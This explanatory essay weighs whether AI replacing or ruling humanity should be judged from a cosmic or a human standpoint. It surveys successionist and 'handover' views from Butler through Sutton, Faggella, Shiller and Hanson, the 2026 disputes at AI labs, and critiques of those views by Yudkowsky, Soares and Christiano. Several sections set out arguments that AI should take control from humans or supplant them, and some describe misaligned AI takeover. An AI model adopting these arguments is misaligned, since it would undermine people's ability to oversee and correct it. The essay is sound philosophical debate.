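# Should AI's future be judged from a cosmic standpoint or from humanity's own?

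## The two standpoints and the dispute between them

Philosophers, AI researchers and technology executives disagree about how to judge a future in which artificial intelligence becomes far more capable than people and perhaps takes their place. Some take an impartial, or cosmic, standpoint and ask how much value such a future would contain, regardless of who realizes it. Others defend human partiality, which means giving extra weight to humanity's survival, interests or self-government because they are ours. The philosophical disagreement is old, but it became practical in the 2020s, when companies set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability in nearly everything.

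The best-known phrase for the impartial standpoint comes from the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he held that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". The phrase is a figure of speech for judging without regard to who one happens to be. Sidgwick counted every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including animals and future generations, and thought that the total is what matters. A large population is therefore better than a smaller, happier one if its size multiplied by its average happiness is greater. This reasoning makes no reference to species or to what a mind is made of. But Sidgwick also admitted that he had no argument that forces a person to give up their own standpoint for the universe's, which leaves room for partiality toward humans.

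A simple calculation shows when the two standpoints disagree. Suppose the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with each individual's wellbeing multiplied by a weight. An impartial judge gives everyone a weight of 1. A judge who is partial to humanity gives humans a higher weight, say 3, and AIs a weight of 1. If a human future holds 10 units of wellbeing and an AI future holds 20, the impartial judge prefers the AI future, 20 to 10, while the partial judge prefers the human one, 30 to 20. If the AI future held 40 units, the partial judge would prefer it too.

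Many people would not change sides however much wellbeing there was elsewhere, so they can't just be giving human wellbeing more weight. They value humanity's survival, or its control over its own affairs, as something that wellbeing elsewhere doesn't replace. *Why I am not a successionist*, for example, concedes that a definition of moral value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. It bases its case instead on "a preference toward my own kind", the same preference that stops people from trading their relatives for smarter and kinder strangers.

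### Whose interests, whose control, whose survival

The dispute runs together three questions: whose interests count, who steers, and who continues to exist.

Philosophers call a being a moral patient if its interests matter morally for its own sake. Someone partial to humanity can accept that some AIs might be moral patients and still put people first. Critics call that ranking speciesism, which means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. Many people on both sides profess cosmopolitan values, meaning that they welcome flourishing in any kind of mind. Even strictly equal treatment could go badly for humans. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have described super-beneficiaries, possible digital minds that gain far more wellbeing from the same resources than a human does. If such minds existed, someone who gave human interests full weight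 would still send most of the resources to them.

Control should also be distinguished from existence, as the writer Rudolf Laine did in 2026. In control succession, AIs rather than humans steer the future, whether or not humans survive. In experiential succession, AIs replace humans as the beings whose experiences make the world matter. Laine finds the mildest form of control succession reasonable, since incorruptible AIs might allow better institutions than layers of human officials do, but objects to the idea that people should stop choosing and judging altogether, even about their own lives. Control succession could happen through a handover, in which humans deliberately and peacefully give AI lasting authority over society, or through seizure by an unaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its makers or humanity intended.

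Successionism is the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the word, "for lack of a better term", in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), to mean accepting machines as a successor species. That definition includes people who are merely indifferent to the replacement. By 2026 journalists were using the word for a more fervent view. Sigal Samuel of Vox defined AI successionists as people who think that AI is humanity's rightful heir and that even aligning it with human values is wrong.

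Three imagined futures show how the distinctions work. In one, living humans are healthy, safe and numerous, and a benevolent AI that nobody can dismiss makes the important decisions. This is control succession without experiential succession. An impartial judge cares who rules only so far as it affects the result, and so approves if the AI governs better than people would have. Partial judges who care about human survival and welfare can be content, but those who care about self-government have lost it.

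Suppose that conscious AIs replace humans, live rich and happy lives, and vastly outnumber the people who came before. Both kinds of succession have then happened, and here the two standpoints conflict. An impartial judge weighs what humans suffered and lost along the way against what came afterwards, and may well approve. A partial judge sees the end of humanity as a loss, and gives the AIs' happiness much less weight in making up for it, or none.

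Most of the dispute disappears if the AIs that succeed humanity feel nothing. Control succession would be complete, because the machines would steer the future, but they would not replace humans as conscious beings. Anyone who places value in conscious experience, as Sidgwick did, must conclude that such a universe has no value, however much activity it contains. The standard example is the paperclipper, an imagined superintelligence that turns everything into something worthless, such as paperclips. Successionists have as much reason to dread it as anyone, unless they find value in intelligence or complexity that no one experiences. One difficulty is that a civilization of conscious AIs and one of unconscious machines might look identical from outside.

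People who favor AI control argue from both standpoints. The computer scientist Richard Sutton and the writer Daniel Faggella welcome AI successors on broadly cosmic grounds. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and probably the most widely read blogger on AI risk, argues on human grounds in *Against Against Handover* (October 2026), which defends AI rule as a service to people. Alexander describes several versions of handover. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, takes Alexander to favor the fifth, "God", in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". That version is somewhat harder to defend on human grounds, because the AI would choose a direction for itself as well as for humanity, and people who disliked its choice could rely only on its goodwill.

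The reverse pairing is just as coherent. A person can judge the future only by the total value it contains and still insist on human control, because they expect that an AI left to its own goals would create very little of value in the universe.

### From Butler's letter to the Page and Musk quarrel

The idea of machine successors is older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals, that people were creating their own successors, and that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He conceded that people might be better off as well-kept domestic animals, but ended by demanding a war to the death against every machine. Butler was at least half joking, but his letter already describes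 both a benevolent handover to machines and a refusal of it out of loyalty to humanity.

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec dropped the call to war and described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, to whom humanity would eventually give way, as parents do. The family language matters because it lets people extend to robots the partiality they feel toward their own descendants. Moravec also imagined a surgeon moving a human mind into a computer piece by piece, in which case the parent and the child would be the same person.

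Hugo de Garis, another AI researcher, expected the disagreement to lead to a war that would kill billions. *The Artilect War* (2005) divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build godlike machines as a kind of cosmic duty, and Terrans, who put humanity first and would fight to prevent it. Despite this forecast, de Garis leaned toward the Cosmists. The inventor Ray Kurzweil presented an optimistic version of the cosmic view the same year in *The Singularity Is Near*, where history ends with intelligence spreading through matter until the universe "wakes up". Kurzweil insisted that this civilization would still be human, because people would have merged with their machines.

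The word "speciesist" then reached Silicon Valley in an argument between two friends, Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk. The accounts agree that Musk worried AI might make humanity extinct, and that Page thought digital minds would be the next stage of evolution and called Musk a speciesist for objecting. The accounts differ on the date. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the exchange at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while the *New York Times*, also in 2023, placed it at his birthday party in July 2015. The two men may have had the argument more than once, or one account may have the wrong year. The physicist Max Tegmark had told the story earlier, in *Life 3.0* (2017). Page seems never to have published his own version, so the industry's best-known statement of successionism comes from other people's accounts. Musk co-founded OpenAI at the end of 2015, and Teslo writes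 that Musk's interest in AI began as a way to fight Page's successionism.

### The dispute in late 2026

Musk's own position now looks different. On October 5, 2026, he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Musk had used the same image in 2014 to express a fear, hoping that humans were not merely a bootloader. Émile Torres (2026) reproduces the new post and the reactions to it in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read it as readiness to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, took it to mean a successor species. Both readings infer a lot from one sentence, and Musk did not write that humans should die out. Still, he measured humanity's success by what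 it starts up, which a judge partial to humanity would never do.

Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that focusing on successionists is far too narrow. Many people who reject successionism still want posthumans to take over, provided the posthumans are extensions of us, such as people with redesigned bodies or minds running as software. Torres's examples include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued for merging with machines and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later digitization. Torres then distinguishes a coexistence view, in which ordinary humans live alongside posthumans, from a replacement view, in which they don't, and argues that coexistence would lead to replacement because posthumans would have no reason to keep people who consume resources and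 are of no use to them.

The distinction between extension and replacement is useful because it shows where human partiality is vague. Someone who favors "our own" has to decide whether an uploaded mind is still one of us. The collapse argument is weaker because it assumes that posthumans would keep others around only for their usefulness, while people who hope for coexistence are hoping for posthumans with better values. Torres gives a reason to doubt that hope but does not show that those who hold it want humanity gone.

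The louder argument that autumn was about control. In an October lecture at Harvard, Ball attacked what he called a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will displace humans as the force behind companies and governments. He said people share this view because they feel it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The consensus, if there is one, is therefore a forecast, and it leaves open whether anyone should want humans to lose control. Ball also thinks the forecast is poor. He argues that if its adherents had been told five or ten years ago what today's systems can do, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is now. But he granted that much of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones.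 He published the argument in November as an essay on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views are personal.

Teslo heard much the same resignation soon after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI lab told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that they saw no other option once superintelligence arrives. Teslo calls the belief that humanity should survive but entrust its direction to AI "handoverism", and distinguishes it from successionism, which seems to have few adherents. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. If that is about right, supporters are a large minority, and many of the others could expect a handover without approving of it, as Ball suggests.

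On November 25, Madison Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that a safe transfer of authority will happen and in many cases should. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, in which refusing to let a machine decide looks irrational or even unethical once it is demonstrably better at preventing deaths. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

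Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and that society should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Amodei accused the report of blurring the difference between an AI governing society and an AI completing a task, such as designing a drug from start to finish. Axios stood by its story.

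Amodei's older remarks are less damning in context than in short quotation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) repeats his 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and order humans around. According to Mills, he was talking about running research groups, with AIs in the professor's role. Amodei went further in February 2026, when he said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but he has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. That second view judges from humanity's own standpoint, since it accepts a worse outcome to keep people in charge.

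Observers disagree about Amodei's denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds it consistent with everything Amodei has said in public. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mills's sources and Amodei could both be right, because the sources described the views of employees and Amodei answered for himself.

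Rival executives had opposed handover before the Axios report. Altman called the idea terrible earlier in November, and on November 22 Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Amodei retorted that some rivals repeat slogans about human control while building the same products. Mowshowitz complains that all the companies know people don't want a handover and have no better plan. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes keeping humans in charge by using well-behaved AIs to monitor and outpace the others. Mowshowitz notes that this needs a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set. The only alternative to handover that Mowshowitz considers no worse is not building superintelligence.

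## Arguments that the universe gains when AI succeeds humanity

In 2026, many people who expected a handover to AI saw it as something they would have to put up with. A smaller group of scientists and writers thinks AI successors would make the universe better, or at least no worse, and that people should welcome them. Some argue from the direction in which the universe seems to be heading, and others from what future minds could do or how happy they could be. The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are simply our descendants. An objection that refutes one of these arguments often doesn't affect the others.

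### The direction of the universe

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for developing reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial, error and reward. He explained his view of succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025, in the interview *Richard Sutton*. It combines a forecast with a judgment of value:

1. Humanity has no government or shared point of view that could settle how the world should be run.
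2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. Succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is therefore inevitable.
6. From the point of view of the universe this is a great transition, so people should be proud of it.

Sutton sees the universe as passing through great stages, from dust to stars to planets to life, and now to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds would be different because their makers would understand them and could change them, and those minds could then design others. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at UCLA in February, Sutton called AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development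 and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He is also trying to bring it about, having left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

Today's large language models count as replicators by Sutton's test, since companies can copy them at will but don't really understand how they work. He might not mind, because he considers language models a dead end, but it means the pride he recommends is for machines that nobody has built yet.

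Patel accepted the forecast but resisted the value judgment. He said the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and a Russian who thought the tsar was ruling badly would still have wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He added that calling the AIs family does little to resolve this concern, since the Nazis were human and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis.

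Sutton replied that the present is worse than people admit. He is open to change because, he said, most of humanity has no influence over nuclear weapons or nation states. He also thinks it presumptuous for one species on one planet to dictate the long-term future, and expects that people who try will end up in conflict. He expressed the same distrust of control in a lecture in Singapore, saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", according to the National University of Singapore's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025).

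Patel then compared AIs to children. Good parents don't choose their children's careers, but they do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but accepted the idea of general principles and added that any change should be voluntary. The last point is a large concession, because if people may insist that a change be voluntary, they may also refuse it, and then succession isn't inevitable.

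Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of neural networks, holds a similar view on a larger scale. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls* (2017), he predicts that self-replicating robot factories will fill the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and the reachable universe within billions of years. He expects humans to play no significant part, because space is hostile to them and uploaded minds would have to change beyond recognition to compete. "But that's OK", Schmidhuber writes, since human civilization is one step on the universe's path towards higher complexity. He gave a similar lecture in Croatia in May 2026, according to Media Marketing's *While the world is discovering ChatGPT, Jürgen Schmidhuber is already talking about colonizing the galaxy* (2026).

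Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, puts the idea in terms of thermodynamics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the movement in 2022, and its early manifesto drew on Jeremy England's theory that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more energy. Intelligent life does this very well, so Verdon thinks the universe is biased toward smarter civilizations that use more energy. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him calling e/acc a "meta-religion" with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The movement advocates building advanced AI as fast as possible.

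Even if the physics is right, it describes what tends to happen, and much of that is bad. The second law of thermodynamics also points toward a cold, dead universe, and nobody thinks people should hasten it. Sidgwick's "point of view of the universe" doesn't support the argument either, because by his standard the change from dust to stars had no value until something could feel.

Rudolf Laine challenges the view that complexity, or some physical quantity, is the good itself by considering what would result from maximizing such measures. The usual mathematical measure of complexity, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of symbols. A string with no pattern needs a program about as long as itself, so a page of random noise scores higher than a page of Shakespeare. Nearly all strings of a given length score close to the maximum, because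 there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Entropy, a measure of disorder, is greatest when everything is a thin cloud of gas. Its opposite, negentropy, is greatest in a frozen universe where nothing moves.

Defenders can look for a better measure, such as the physicist Charles Bennett's logical depth, which is roughly how long a computer needs to produce an object from its shortest description. Crystals and noise both have low logical depth. But a computer that ran a pointless calculation for a billion years would produce something very deep, even if nobody were there to care about it.

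### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, avoids some of this trouble by making consciousness a requirement. He hosts a series of interviews about intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity", as he puts it in the notes to his episode *Robin Hanson*. His worthy successor is an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His case runs roughly as follows:

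1. What matters most is consciousness, together with life's ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.
2. Humans have only a little of this, and posthuman minds could have vastly more and spread it much further.
3. Whoever can carry more of this value should steer the future.
4. If people can create such a mind, they should let it take over.

Faggella presented the idea in September 2025 at a symposium in New York, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether humans are its best carrier. One researcher from a major AI company told Vox that human extinction would be fine because the human spirit would live on in machines that had learned from human text.

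Faggella's own standard is stricter. A successor must be conscious and capable of open-ended self-creation, meaning that it keeps remaking itself and finding new things to value. An unconscious superintelligence would end what he wants to see continue, and a paperclipper would fail on both counts, since its goal never changes. When Faggella discussed succession with the writer Robert Wright on the NonZero podcast (2026), they spent part of the conversation on scenarios to avoid. The cosmic standpoint gives him a reason for caution that Verdon's advice to hurry leaves out, because a bad successor could ruin the whole future. The cosmologist Martin Rees attached a similar condition in Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*. According to its title, we should step aside if the machines are conscious.

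The weak point is the step from having more value to having authority. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks in *Superhuman Moral Standing* whether some beings could deserve priority over us as we do over frogs, for instance because they can feel vastly more pleasure. Perhaps they could, but that would be a reason to look after them well, not to give them authority. A hospital doesn't put the patient who would benefit most from treatment in charge. Faggella's best reply is that a mind that experiences more kinds of value would also be better at creating it. That may be true of its own kind of value, but the mind might not care about anyone else's.

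Faggella says such a mind would have more "potentia", Spinoza's word for a thing's power to act. He uses it for the whole range of powers by which life persists and grows. Laine thinks the unfamiliar word merely hides the problem with complexity and entropy. The term is hard to define. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, interprets it as "the spark of life", but only "as far as I can tell".

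Potentia does avoid the silliest results, since neither gas nor a frozen universe is conscious or creates anything. But a conscious, endlessly inventive tyrant might still score very well, and so might a galaxy of brilliant minds in pain. Faggella's two requirements can also conflict, because a mind free to remake itself without limit might find consciousness a waste of energy and get rid of it. He could respond that happiness and love also go wrong when someone defines them narrowly and maximizes them, as Laine himself points out. But most people don't propose to hand over the world because of a definition of love. If potentia is to decide who rules, somebody has to be able to tell which AI has enough of the right kind.

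### Shiller's argument from welfare

Derek Shiller's case is easier to assess because he states his principles exactly. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, published in the journal Bioethics in 2017, asks whose lives would go best:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out what spoils human lives, such as aging, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
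3. Resources are finite, and the same land, energy and materials would produce more wellbeing if they went to these creatures.
4. When people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Once such creatures are possible, people should therefore engineer humanity's extinction and devote the resources to them.

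Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't say that refusing would be wrong. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines humanity dying out gradually as each generation has fewer children than the last. People could still have human children if they wanted.

Shiller spends most of the argument defending the principle about future generations, starting with the example of pollution. Nearly everyone agrees that it's wrong to enrich ourselves by leaving future people a much worse climate. But a different policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer from the bad climate would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. It must be wrong because we chose a lower level of wellbeing over a higher one, which would give us a matching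 reason to choose the higher level when we can. Shiller adds that almost every large policy does some harm in the far future, so hardly any would be permissible if only the harms counted.

Shiller also answers several objections. Struggle and failure may make lives better, but he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had the ideal amount, and designers could give artificial creatures whatever amount is best. Medicine might perfect humans instead, but he argues that our bodies weren't built for easy repair and will still need food and space. Some people value humanity for the variety it adds to the world. Shiller replies that artificial minds could vary far more than we do, and that a small human community could survive for diversity's sake.

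Shiller thinks skeptics could reasonably doubt that artificial minds are possible, or that we could know we had made one. But his argument has a problem even if we can make such minds and know that we have. He considers only the Earth's resources, and as Schmidhuber notes, the biosphere receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Suppose the Sun supplies a billion units of energy, and artificial creatures get ten units of wellbeing from each while humans get one. If the artificial creatures take everything, total wellbeing is 10 billion units. If humans keep one unit of energy, the total falls by nine. Under Shiller's principle, we should make small sacrifices that bring great improvements, and a gain of nine units in 10 billion is not a great improvement.

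He could reply that Earth may be all there is to share for a long time. That is fair, but then the argument supports extinction only while AIs can't leave, and replacement by falling birth rates would take centuries. His other answer is that attachment to our species is a bias like attachment to our race or sex. Even if he is right, the universe would gain very little from humanity's absence.

### Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants

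Hanson doesn't need AIs to be happier than people. He argues that their arrival would be no stranger than what was going to happen anyway:

1. A thing's descendants are whatever inherits the features that shape its behavior, whether through DNA or by some other route.
2. Humans now pass on most of these features through culture, and AIs are inheriting human culture.
3. AIs are therefore our descendants.
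4. The values of our biological descendants will also drift far from ours.
5. People who would accept strange human descendants have no good reason to reject strange AI ones.

If this argument works, it shows only that the universe loses nothing special when AI takes over. It still matters to the other arguments, because the takeover would then be an ordinary change of generations rather than a catastrophe.

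In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" because their makers are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty. He compares people who fear AI to someone who would ban leaving Earth because space settlers might one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He says natural selection favors creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones.

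But the fact that selection favors something isn't a reason to want it. People who use contraception, for example, choose against what selection favors. Hanson's definition is also very broad. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he admits that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, those pebbles are technically your descendants. He answers that descendants deserve more indulgence if they inherit more from us, need our support more, are likely to spread widely and do less harm to our other descendants. He thinks advanced AIs will do well on these criteria. But an AI that displaced our children would do very badly on the last one, which is the one people are worried about.

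The claim about drifting values is harder to dismiss. Overcoming Bias' *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* bases it on the assumptions that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our descendants would then soon hold values foreign to ours, possibly while we are still alive and weaker than they are.

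The usual reply is that gradual change shaped by people differs from abrupt replacement. Parents raise their children and argue with them, and the children sometimes persuade their parents. Someone might have persuaded an ancient Greek that slavery is wrong, and he could then have endorsed the change. An AI takeover would give people no such chance to be persuaded. Hanson would say that this describes a slower world than the one we are entering, where a decade might bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at today's rate. He also doubts that reasoned argument did much to change values in the past.

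If Hanson is right on both counts, people who care about the future should worry more about where human values are going and try harder to influence them. It would be odd for them to worry less about AI. Hanson's calm also depends on AI developing slowly. In 2023 he wrote that AIs were at least decades away from replacing humans at most job tasks, which already looks like a poor forecast. He acknowledges that a single AI that suddenly outgrew everyone else would be less likely to respect the property of obsolete humans.

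### Whether smarter means kinder

Much of this optimism rests on the hope that greater intelligence brings better morals. According to Vox, successionists believe that AIs could become our moral superiors. This hope has some basis, since moral progress has often come from people thinking more clearly about whom they were excluding from moral concern, and a superintelligence would presumably think very clearly.

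Still, clear thinking does not guarantee good behavior. There would have to be moral truths that reasoning can discover, and the AI would have to care about them, unlike a clever swindler who understands that fraud is wrong and commits it anyway.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to expect a worse outcome in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that selection operates wherever things vary and compete, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic toward others. AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans may therefore be the ones that survive. Hendrycks relies on the same general Darwinism as Hanson, and concludes that humanity could lose control of its future to agents with undesirable traits. Greater intelligence wouldn't remove the selection pressure, and might only make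 selfish agents more effective. Hendrycks doesn't show that this must happen, since people also choose which AIs to build and keep, but he does show why nobody should assume that AIs will become kind without deliberate effort.

Some people who favor giving AI authority accept this. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants most high-stakes decisions to go to AIs whose values develop through philosophical reflection, but only once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Even Sutton told his audience in Singapore that AIs brought up where cooperation doesn't benefit them will not cooperate.

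## Whether a future run by AI would be good by impartial standards

Much of the opposition to AI succession comes from people who judge it by impartial standards. They would be delighted by strange machines that flourish, but they think the machines companies are likely to build would produce almost nothing of value.

### Yudkowsky on the fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has probably done more than anyone to spread the fear of AI takeover, made the case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He is happy with a future full of beings who look nothing like us and whose pleasures he couldn't understand. In his view that is what success looks like, but it won't happen by itself:

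1. Good things come about because some mind values them and acts to create them.
2. What people value has many parts, and the loss of certain single parts would leave the future nearly worthless.
3. Human brains contain these parts because of humanity's particular history, and most possible minds lack them.
4. Greater intelligence wouldn't supply them, since a mind that wants only paperclips has no reason to start wanting anything else.
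5. Unless the minds that run the future inherit human values in detail, it will therefore contain almost nothing of worth.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of our values to show how leaving one out could ruin the future. A mind that never got bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A mind that placed no value on experience might make real discoveries that no conscious being would enjoy.

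Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored. An efficient mind, he says, would try new things only as long as doing so was useful, and would then stick to the best option it had found, like a diner who tries every restaurant in town and then orders the same dish every night for life. On his view, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is an accident of evolution.

How much of this an impartial judge must accept depends on what they count as valuable. A judge who only adds up pleasure would rate one blissful moment repeated forever very highly, and would mind the loss of consciousness but not of boredom. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and adds that people might want to befriend aliens who had evolved just these three. That standard also makes value look less delicate, because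 an AI could get a lot wrong and still meet it.

### Soares's odds

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, considers the objection that it seems odd to call yourself cosmopolitan and then prefer human values to everyone else's. He answers that welcoming other minds is itself something humans value, and other minds may not. In his example, a species of intelligent ants is about to exterminate a weaker and gentler species. A cosmopolitan wants both to flourish and will protect the weaker one. Soares argues that it would be absurd to care less about the victims as a compromise with the ants.

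Soares sorts possible futures into seven classes and assigns them off-the-cuff odds. A strong utopia realizes at least 95 percent of the future's potential value. A weak utopia falls short of that but is still glorious by human standards, and a "pretty good" future is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. Two kinds of "meh" future are worse than these but no worse than an empty universe: one with a lot of conscious experience, and one with little or none, such as a future full of paperclips. A weak dystopia is worse than an empty universe, and a strong dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

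The table shows his odds, converted to percentages, for a humanity that never builds superintelligence. He thinks such a humanity would have an 80 percent chance of eventually losing its part of the universe to aliens or their AIs, so he also considers what would happen if everyone left humanity alone.

| Class of future | Allowing for aliens | If nobody interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 3% | 14% |
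| Weak utopia | 15% | 68% |
| Pretty good | 21% | 3% |
| Conscious meh | 15% | 7% |
| Unconscious meh | 42% | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | 3% | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 | about 0 |

If people build superintelligence and manage to aim it at what they would ideally want, Soares considers utopia practically certain. If the superintelligence is misaligned, he expects a wasteland of tiny, meaningless molecular structures. He would rather leave the universe to a random species of aliens, because they would have evolved somewhat as we did and might have come to care about others. Soares also wants humanity to create digital people and explore the galaxies with them, so his view isn't a prejudice against machines.

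He is especially pessimistic about consciousness. He is about 90 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of hundreds of randomly produced superintelligences would be conscious. To show that power doesn't require conscious experience, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe until it ends up full of paperclips. The machine would look like a brilliant planner from outside, even though it never thinks or feels anything.

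The time machine example shows only that such a thing is conceivable. Real AIs learn from human writing. Soares doesn't set out the theory of consciousness behind his 90 percent figure. He is less strict than Sidgwick about what matters, since he finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, prefer a galaxy of fascinating but unconscious aliens to an empty one.

### Christiano's good successors

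Soares expects almost any misaligned AI to be a disaster. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, was more open to exceptions in a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable. His best guess at the highest-impact question in moral philosophy was which AIs would make good successors.

Christiano calls an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If an aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. He thinks people are too quick to assume that AIs will meet this high standard. They picture AIs as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange art, but he says it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe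 and maximizing some strange equivalent of profit.

He also warns against confusing an AI's welfare with its wishes. A conscious AI might deserve kindness and still want something worthless. Companies will be able to make AIs that are very good at seeming sympathetic, and anyone who doubts that such an AI should run the world may then look like a moral monster.

But Christiano also rejects the opposite view, that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. His argument starts from the golden rule. He would feel uneasy about Earth mistreating the people of Alpha Centauri, just as he would about one country mistreating another. If alignment is very hard, humanity may be in a similar position toward an unaligned AI, holding all the power simply because humans got here first.

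Christiano develops this into a thought experiment. Instead of running a 10 percent risk of extinction, a civilization could simulate evolution until another civilization appeared, then give its world to that civilization. If every civilization did this, they would swap homes and nobody would have to take the risk. Selfish civilizations could exploit the scheme by accepting a new world without giving up their own, so Christiano would test the simulated civilizations and release only those found willing to make the same offer. A civilization considering the offer also has a selfish reason to take part, because it might be in a simulation run to test its kindness.

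Christiano calls the plan completely insane and doesn't recommend it. He uses it to argue that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors, in which case there are probably many more. Critics replied that predicting what simulated aliens would do once free might be as hard as aligning an AI. He answered that the aliens' makers could rerun the simulation and watch the aliens under many conditions. Even if he is right about that, the argument works best for minds with a history much like ours, and a company's AI has a very different one.

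He estimated that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover 25 percent of the expected value that humanity would lose by failing at alignment, though he thought further reflection could change the figure to zero or to more than 90 percent. He still preferred aligned AI by a wide margin, because it would leave people time to think before doing anything irreversible.

### Barnett and his critics

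The AI researcher Matthew Barnett is much less worried. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he points out that a total utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences get satisfied, so making AIs want what humans want does no good in itself. By impartial standards, alignment helps only if aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. Barnett finds only weak reasons to believe either.

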